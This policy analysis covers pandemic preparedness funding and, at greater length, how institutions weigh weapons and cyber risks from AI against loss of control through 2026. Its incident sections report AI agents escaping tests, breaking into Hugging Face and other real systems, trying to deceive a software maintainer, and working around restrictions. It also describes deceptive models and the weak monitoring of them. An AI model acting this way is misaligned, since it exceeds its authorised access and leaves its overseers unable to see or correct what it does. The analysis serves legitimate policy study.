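Leaders' interest in pandemic risk has faded. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, suggests that other global crises have reduced it, which would be an example of crowding out, although people also tire of a subject they associate with lockdowns. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to three, with the United States voting against. The declaration puts the funding gap at $15 billion a year, according to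 Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. By comparison, the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February, according to Fletcher (2026), in *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*.

In the United States, public health agencies' budgets have held up better than their staffing. Congress kept funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at about $9.1 billion in 2026. But by May the agency had about 28% fewer staff than in autumn 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). State and local governments have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic funds since January 2025 (Abramsky, *Experts Sound the Alarm*, 2026).

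In July 2026, federal health agencies published a plan to spend $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. The plan covers pandemics, drug-resistant infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so natural outbreaks and weapons still share a budget. About $33 billion would go to the agency that develops and buys vaccines, drugs and tests.

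Some health leaders have returned to the language of the 1990s. At a summit in Berlin in October 2026, officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security instead of optional health spending. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) links the proposal to shrinking health and aid budgets. The drug industry would benefit from the extra orders, but the speakers are probably right that defence ministries have more money to offer. After 2001, security funding paid for a lot of useful public health work, but also for large purchases of anthrax vaccine.

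## Whether AI risk agendas favour weapons and cyber over loss of control

An institution can show that a risk is on its agenda by naming it, testing for it, setting a threshold that triggers action, or spending money and staff time on it. A legislature can also make dealing with the risk a legal duty. How an institution divides its money and staff between risks is usually better evidence of its priorities than which risks it names, but institutions publish little about this.

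The evidence below runs to mid-July 2026, when loss of control was still mostly a prediction. Just afterwards, the public learned that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems.

### Naming the risk

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 safety documents, ten from AI companies and one from the American standards agency NIST. It found that they "almost universally" gave CBRN weapons the highest risk rating, under labels such as "Critical Risk" and "Catastrophic Malicious Use".

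This is limited evidence about loss of control. Several risks can share a top category, and Kumar and colleagues, who were studying how easily people get past models' safeguards, did not record where the documents put loss of control. Their list is also uneven. The NIST entry, for example, is a general rating for anything that could cost lives.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a wider review, Bengio and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks also cover autonomous behaviour by AI systems. They also found that in 2025 several companies added misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. One of these companies was Google DeepMind, whose September 2025 framework covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

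Risk agendas therefore name loss of control only slightly less readily than weapons and cyber. Companies do much worse with dangers that nobody has listed yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks and had no process for finding new ones. Loss of control was listed because researchers had been warning about it for years, and a more unusual danger without such advocates would be less likely to be included.

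### Testing for it

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues (2025) measured what standard AI tests cover. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks (sets of questions for comparing models) to the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's code of practice. On average, more than half of the relevant questions in a benchmark were about a model's tendency to make things up. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

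The benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' count were mostly general exams in knowledge and reasoning, and none was designed to test whether a model would escape. Some specialist tests do examine loss of control. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks that a model might need to do to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. The count of zero therefore shows that loss of control was missing from routine exams, but it is little evidence about specialist testing. The count dates from August 2025, so it excludes any newer benchmarks.

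Many companies weren't testing properly for weapons either. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025 found that only three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Companies that test their models for weapons risks can get help from people who already understand the weapons. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, to build a filter for worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Specialists' ability to recognise a dangerous plan also made possible a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025. People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists marked them. People who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, while people with only basic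 internet resources scored 25%.

A comparable trial is harder to design for loss of control. A tester wants to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape, but the model may behave differently if it can tell that the chance isn't real. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Biosecurity testers have some of the same trouble, because a model could hide what it knows about pathogens. But they are measuring an ability, which they can often draw out by asking in different ways, and they don't have to guess at the model's intentions.

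Testing does seem to favour weapons and cyber over loss of control, partly because templates already exist for the familiar threats. The rest of the imbalance comes from the difficulty of testing for loss of control, which would remain even without those threats.

### Setting a threshold

A company uses a threshold to specify what it will do if a test goes badly. For example, it might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model can substantially help a novice make a pathogen.

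Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the frameworks scored poorly, from 8% for Cohere's to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%. Measures against loss of control, which they call "vastly underdeveloped", were among the weakest parts. Companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would put in place.

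However, the frameworks were vague about familiar threats too. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" that let them decide later. The scores also measure only what companies have written down, and a company might do more or less than its framework promises.

Their standard may be a little too strict for loss of control, since aviation and nuclear power have never had to handle a machine that resists its operators. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices, such as internal audits, from other industries, but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risks. If so, templates from other industries help most with the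 parts of safety that have little to do with AI.

Companies first acted on their risk thresholds because of familiar threats. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July over biological risks from an agent built into ChatGPT, and in February 2026 over cyberattack risks from a coding model.

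OpenAI's rules help explain this order. Its April 2025 framework has "tracked" categories, with thresholds that require safeguards, and "research" categories, which the company studies but doesn't yet tie to firm thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, severe and measurable, among other criteria. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards in the research group.

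Under this rule, a company makes no firm commitments on risks it lacks good tests for. A plausible and severe risk could stay in the research group for years because nobody had worked out how to measure it. It's still reasonable to want a measure before setting a threshold, because a company can't act on a number it doesn't have. Of the five signs, thresholds probably show the clearest tilt.

### Spending money and staff time

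No government or AI company seems to publish a full breakdown of its spending by type of AI risk. The available figures are mixed on whether weapons and cyber risks get priority over loss of control.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has a budget of about £66 million a year, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When ministers renamed it, they said it would focus on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. But five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, so its agenda is broader than its new name suggests.

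Some private funders have put a lot of money into research on the novel threat, loss of control. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also supported biosecurity for years, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Much of the research it wanted concerned models that might deceive their operators or resist oversight.

The United States has spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence since 2001, far more than these sums, but it would have spent most of that money even if nobody had invented AI. It would be fairer to compare how many people work on AI-assisted weapons with how many work on loss of control, but those numbers aren't public.

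An institution that wanted to publish its spending by risk would still have trouble assigning its staff to one risk or another. An engineer who secures a model's weights protects them from thieves and also makes it harder for the model to copy itself to another computer. Stelling and colleagues put both protections in the same category of safeguard. An accountant could reasonably charge the engineer's salary to cyber, to loss of control, or half to each, and that choice would change how much the institution appears to favour cyber.

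### Making it a legal duty

The main laws on advanced AI place little extra emphasis on weapons. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

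Under the last condition, a cyberattack counts when the model acts largely by itself. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down the state's hospitals but directed every step of the attack, that use might fall outside the definition. On cyber, California's law therefore focuses more on autonomous AI than on ordinary misuse, the opposite of what the crowding-out view would lead us to expect.

New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. That version covered CBRN weapons and serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, a similar law that also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

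Federal policy was closer to the tilt that critics describe. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons as areas where powerful models might threaten national security. That passage omitted loss of control, though elsewhere the plan proposed a research programme on AI control, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand. A month earlier the administration had turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

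| | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Helping people carry out attacks, or causing accidents | Helping people carry out large, sophisticated attacks | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help making or releasing a weapon | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model evades its developer's or user's control |
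| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Making or using a weapon | Only as a crime a model commits by itself | Only as a crime a model commits by itself |
| US AI Action Plan | Named as a security risk | Named as a security risk | A research topic |
| CAISI's instructions | Biosecurity and chemical weapons named | Named | Not among the examples |

The word "demonstrable" would have made the instruction favour familiar threats even if its writers had no view about rogue AI. An official can demonstrate the danger of a bioweapon by pointing to past attacks and to trials like Anthropic's. Before the summer of 2026, it was much harder to demonstrate the danger of loss of control.

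The state laws may also protect people less against loss of control than their definitions suggest. California's law treats loss of control the same as weapons and cyber risks, but it relies on the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, and those frameworks treat them differently. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to do research on loss of control can easily keep that promise.

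In one respect, California's law requires more reporting on loss of control than on weapons. Developers must report an actual loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. But even if nobody has been hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The law requires no equivalent early warning when a model has given someone useful advice about anthrax.

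### What experts worry about

If institutions neglect loss of control, a survey of American national security practitioners suggests that disbelief among their staff isn't the main reason. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Respondents picked the three greatest threats AI poses to national security. These were the most common choices.

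| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The same people thought there was a substantial chance of losing control. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. (The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, mistakenly gives 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.)

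A 33% chance over ten years is about 4% a year. The biosecurity programme in the earlier example cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If the two disasters were equally bad, a programme on loss of control would do as much good by cutting a 4% yearly risk by a twentieth.

The respondents probably didn't think loss of control and bioweapons were equally bad. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Many must therefore expect that if people lose control of AI, the result will usually fall well short of mass death. People who believe that can give loss of control a high probability and still rank it below bioweapons without contradicting themselves.

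The comparison between 72% and 39% is also uneven, because the misuse option combined biological and cyber weapons, while the option about ceding agency described only gradual loss of control. Someone who mainly feared a sudden AI takeover might not have chosen the option about ceding agency.

The ranking changed when the survey asked about the armed forces. Respondents' top concern was that AI would speed up military decisions until commanders could no longer keep up, and 62% put this in their top three. Weapons that kill without a human's authorisation came second. Both concerns are about human control, and both ranked above enemy AI eroding America's technological lead. Military officers have worried about command and control for generations, so this result fits the attachment view better than anything in the company frameworks does.

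Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a "smaller but insistent group" of respondents whose written answers said the security community underrates loss of control. Several described people slowly losing skills and oversight, with no sudden break. Others complained that officials had no agreed way to act on a warning sign. If they are right, an official could be quite worried about loss of control and still leave it off the agenda because there is no procedure for acting on it.

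The sample was not representative. The researchers found respondents through professional networks, which probably brought in people already interested in AI risk, and all of them were in the United States. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about loss of control, funded the work. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before the public heard about that month's escapes, and its lead author expects the news would have changed the answers.

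A larger international survey also ranked weapons above loss of control, but by a smaller margin. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert estimated how much harm the risks in their own field might do by 2030.

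The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Misalignment, the category closest to sudden loss of control, was not among them. The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, with and without cost-effective measures against each risk.

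| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing new is done | With cost-effective measures | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Just under half |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |

The gap between weapons and misalignment is about four points and may not be real, since the 95% confidence interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The categories also overlap. The top-ranked category, "dangerous capabilities", includes deception and self-proliferation and covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from criminals, so it contains part of what people mean by loss of control.

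These experts thought that sensible measures would remove about the same share of both risks, as the last column shows. This is weak evidence against the argument that familiar threats deserve priority because people know better what to do about them. It is weak because the survey didn't specify the measures or cover their cost, so it can't show whether the next million dollars would do more good in biosecurity or in alignment research.

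All the experts also named the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and misalignment was again outside the top five. More experts claimed expertise in misalignment (125) than in weapons and cyberattacks (84), so the result wasn't due to weapons specialists dominating the panel. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may affect how people judge risks outside their field, which is close to the availability heuristic. They also say that misalignment is hard to estimate because it has no historical record. Their respondents were AI risk specialists, and many had volunteered, so they may be more worried about all 24 risks than other experts are.

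### Signs of displacement

A low rank for loss of control doesn't show that weapons displaced it, and none of the five signs shows displacement directly. But a few institutions have changed their priorities, and the reasons they gave are some evidence about whether displacement occurred.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it moved most of "model autonomy", a main category in the 2023 version, to its research categories. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there and removed persuasion from the framework. If familiarity kept threats in the main categories, nuclear weapons should have been the most likely to stay. OpenAI seems to have sorted risks by whether it could measure them and expected them soon.

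American federal policy changed in a way that looks more like displacement. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covered models that might help make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Six months later, the passage on security risks in the AI Action Plan included CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but left out loss of control.

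The new administration wanted fewer restraints on AI companies, and nothing suggests that it dropped loss of control to make room for biological weapons. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Weapons and cyberattacks probably stayed on the agenda because they had defenders in the security agencies, while loss of control had few.

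The team that surveyed 272 experts will next study AI developers' public documents to see whether the companies' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). This could show any tilt towards weapons and cyber more precisely than existing evidence does. To show that these risks displaced work on loss of control, the team would also need to follow the same companies over time and find out where people and money went when priorities changed.

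In one fairly well documented case, OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got this share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to do more on security and on preparing for dangerous capabilities as well as on alignment, so by his account, products were taking priority over work on both familiar and novel dangers.

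## What moved loss of control up the agenda in 2026

At the start of 2026, American federal policy treated loss of control as a research topic. By the end of November, Britain's prime minister was calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Two shocks came in between, one in April about hacking and one in July about AI agents that escaped from tests. The three-month gap between them makes it possible to separate some of their effects.

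### A shock about hacking

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss the model.

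The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. By 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, it was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Technology executives objected, and the White House cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. CSIS reports that a leaked draft would have given the government access to new models 90 days early, and the final version cut this to 30 days.

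President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order is almost entirely about cyber security. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of government computers, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It also created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can hack.

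The order does not mention loss of control. A model that deceived its operators but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which is of little use when an AI does so without being told to.

The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons either, and officials would probably have included those if they had simply favoured familiar threats. They seem to have responded to the danger that had just alarmed them, much as Congress did with terrorism after September 2001. The administration had also already left loss of control off its list of security risks in July 2025, so although its omission from the order looks like crowding out, it had little priority to lose.

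Money is a better reason to suspect crowding out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse. Agencies therefore had to find people for the new cyber work, possibly by taking them off other work, and they haven't published where those people came from.

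Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So control got onto the agenda that week, but as a requirement for the government's own AI systems.

The government soon went further than its voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies could no longer treat the scheme as voluntary. The think tank is critical of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

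### Two bills and their dates

Congress was already considering loss of control when the president signed the order. The draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a time stamp from that morning. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user, helping with CBRN weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The draft also counts loss of control as a critical safety incident.

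The draft's thresholds for casualties and damage are the same as those in California's Senate Bill 53, and much of the definition seems to come from that law. If so, loss of control is in this bill mainly because of an earlier AI law, and the alarm over Mythos contributed little.

The AI Kill Switch Act can hardly have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as one. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted the attack, but the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight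 days before OpenAI did. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

The bill's wording also suggests that it wasn't written in response to the escape of OpenAI's models. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, but it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The models escaped during a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they got out, but somebody writing the bill in response to the escape would probably have made clear whether it counted.

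Concern about hacking seems to have shaped the bill. It would amend the Homeland Security Act, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the federal cyber security agency would write the detailed rules. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Mythos and Fable, which it had done a month before the date on the bill's text.

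The Kill Switch Act is therefore fairly good evidence for the attachment view. Officials worried about hacking found that they lacked a clear power to shut down a model, and the bill to create that power also covered models that pursue goals of their own. The evidence would be stronger if the sponsors had said when they began writing the bill. ControlAI, one of the groups that endorsed it, campaigns about human extinction from AI, so advocates may have wanted such a law well before Mythos.

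A second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was also introduced on 23 July, with text dated 22 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the work on the Great American AI Act, whose draft the sponsors had released on 4 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Place of loss of control |
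|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned |
| 4 June | Sponsors release the draft Great American AI Act | Listed as a critical safety incident |
| 13 July | Date on the text of the AI Kill Switch Act | Defined, and grounds for a shutdown order |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
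| 23 July | Sponsors introduce the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts | |
| 12 October | Britain announces new defences against AI risks | To be considered under a cyber security bill |
| 30 November | Prime Minister Andy Burnham speaks to senior MPs | Humans "must always retain control" |

### The escapes

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the models got out of a closed test environment around 9 July. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. The memo calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

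The damage was small. Hugging Face stopped the attack and said the agent had reached a limited set of internal data and some login credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the models it hosts for the public.

Other organisations soon reported their own incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes two of these reports. In one, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

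On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its cyber tests, which allowed internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

The Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. It found that the agents seemed to be trying only to finish their tasks. People could still stop them, so none of the incidents was loss of control in the strict sense. DW nevertheless reported that OpenAI had "lost control", while Nextgov wrote about the cybersecurity threats from advanced models, and both descriptions are reasonable.

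Much of the first official response came through existing channels. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The company brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but METR stressed that it would examine only specific questions.

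On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also describes a separate bill from Moran that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days.

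Existing law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Covino and his co-authors judge that it fell below the reporting thresholds in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws. The public found out because Hugging Face detected the agent and both companies chose to disclose the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because it uses AI in its own defences. If the models had attacked a weaker target, there might have been no focusing event in July.

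### Companies hold back

Some of the best evidence that loss of control rose on companies' agendas is that they made sacrifices because of it. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that according to the *Wall Street Journal* it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Companies had introduced their first stronger safeguards in 2025 because they feared bioweapons, whereas OpenAI stopped this release because of the model's own behaviour.

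Wei Dai assumes that leaders will wait when they can see a serious problem. OpenAI did wait, but only until November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

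Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

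The proposed wait is meant for a situation in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors and people can't keep up. It has little to do with hacking. None of the 2026 incidents involved AI development outpacing people in this way, so Amodei was using the attention they attracted to promote a response to a different form of loss of control.

### Britain's cyber bill

Britain is the clearest case of a government linking loss of control to a familiar threat. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, is mostly about cyber security. The Cabinet Office promises to use AI to find flaws in government systems, after two pilots found more than 1,000. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack using AI.

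The government also said it would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks. It named loss of control as one of these risks, describing it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working together on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers will also look at ways to report near misses, which could fill the gap that let American incidents go unreported.

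We would expect this from Howlett's idea of a spillover window, since ministers already had a bill they could add to. But the cyber bill may have given ministers only a means of acting. The AI Security Institute had studied loss of control for years and had reported its own incident in August, so ministers had other reasons to act and experts to advise them.

A bill designed to protect essential services is a natural place for rules about an agent that disrupts a hospital, but less so for rules about an agent that interferes with safety tests inside the company that made it, where no essential service is affected. The government left itself room to change "the wider regime" as well, so it may yet cover both cases.

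Burnham went further on 30 November, when he warned the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI systems might soon build themselves without human control. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that he spoke after a major "AI-fuelled" attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

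The evidence behind his warning was mostly about cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over a year, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long if they doubled every eight months, and about 5.3 times as long if they doubled every five. The National Cyber Security Centre also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

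An AI that is better at hacking isn't necessarily harder to control, and a person may have directed an AI-fuelled attack. Burnham's argument was still reasonable, because a failure of control does more harm if the system is more capable. A familiar kind of attack gave him an occasion to talk about a novel threat, which is crowding in, at least of a prime minister's attention. We don't yet know whether analysts and money will follow.

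### Rival causes

Growing capability explains more of this history than any other single cause. The newer models got past the obstacle in OpenAI's test environment where, OpenAI said, earlier models had given up. Better hacking ability also made Mythos alarming in the first place.

This makes the attachment view harder to confirm. Attention to both cyber risk and loss of control may have risen because the same models were getting better at hacking and at acting on their own, with neither concern doing much to raise the other. Howlett's Canadian data had a similar problem.

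Insiders' warnings alone can't explain the timing, because they had been going on for years. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that for insiders "the real news" is that rogue AI is in the news. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, though gathering 1,100 signatures may have taken longer. But years of warnings had produced definitions and draft rules that legislators could use, which is how specialists matter in Kingdon's theory.

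The American midterm elections in November gave politicians another reason to act. CSIS describes the public as sceptical of AI and wanting more regulation, and the Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The elections may help explain why two bipartisan bills appeared in July. They are a weaker explanation for the White House's light-touch order, which went against what most voters seemed to want. Britain also moved in the same direction without a midterm election.

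Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), also lists rogue behaviour by AI models among the reasons for Trump's June directives, along with the hacking ability of Mythos and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. The last two are easier to believe, because the article appeared in September, after the summer's escapes, and an order prompted by rogue behaviour would surely have mentioned it.

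Loss of control ranked low while it was mostly a prediction and rose within weeks of real incidents, which also supports the view that novel threats are not unfairly neglected. On this view, officials were sensibly waiting for evidence. However, the national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues answered before the July disclosures, and they took the danger seriously without needing an escape to convince them. Many officials may have needed one, as the availability heuristic suggests. The July attack, like the Three Mile Island accident, then had an effect out of proportion to its damage.

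### Containing and controlling

After the escapes, AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

OpenAI found evidence of the escape nine or ten days after it happened, and after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. OpenAI later said that its agents had worked together on planning the hack in early May. Hugging Face's cyber defences worked well to protect the company, but OpenAI could not use them to see what its own models were doing.

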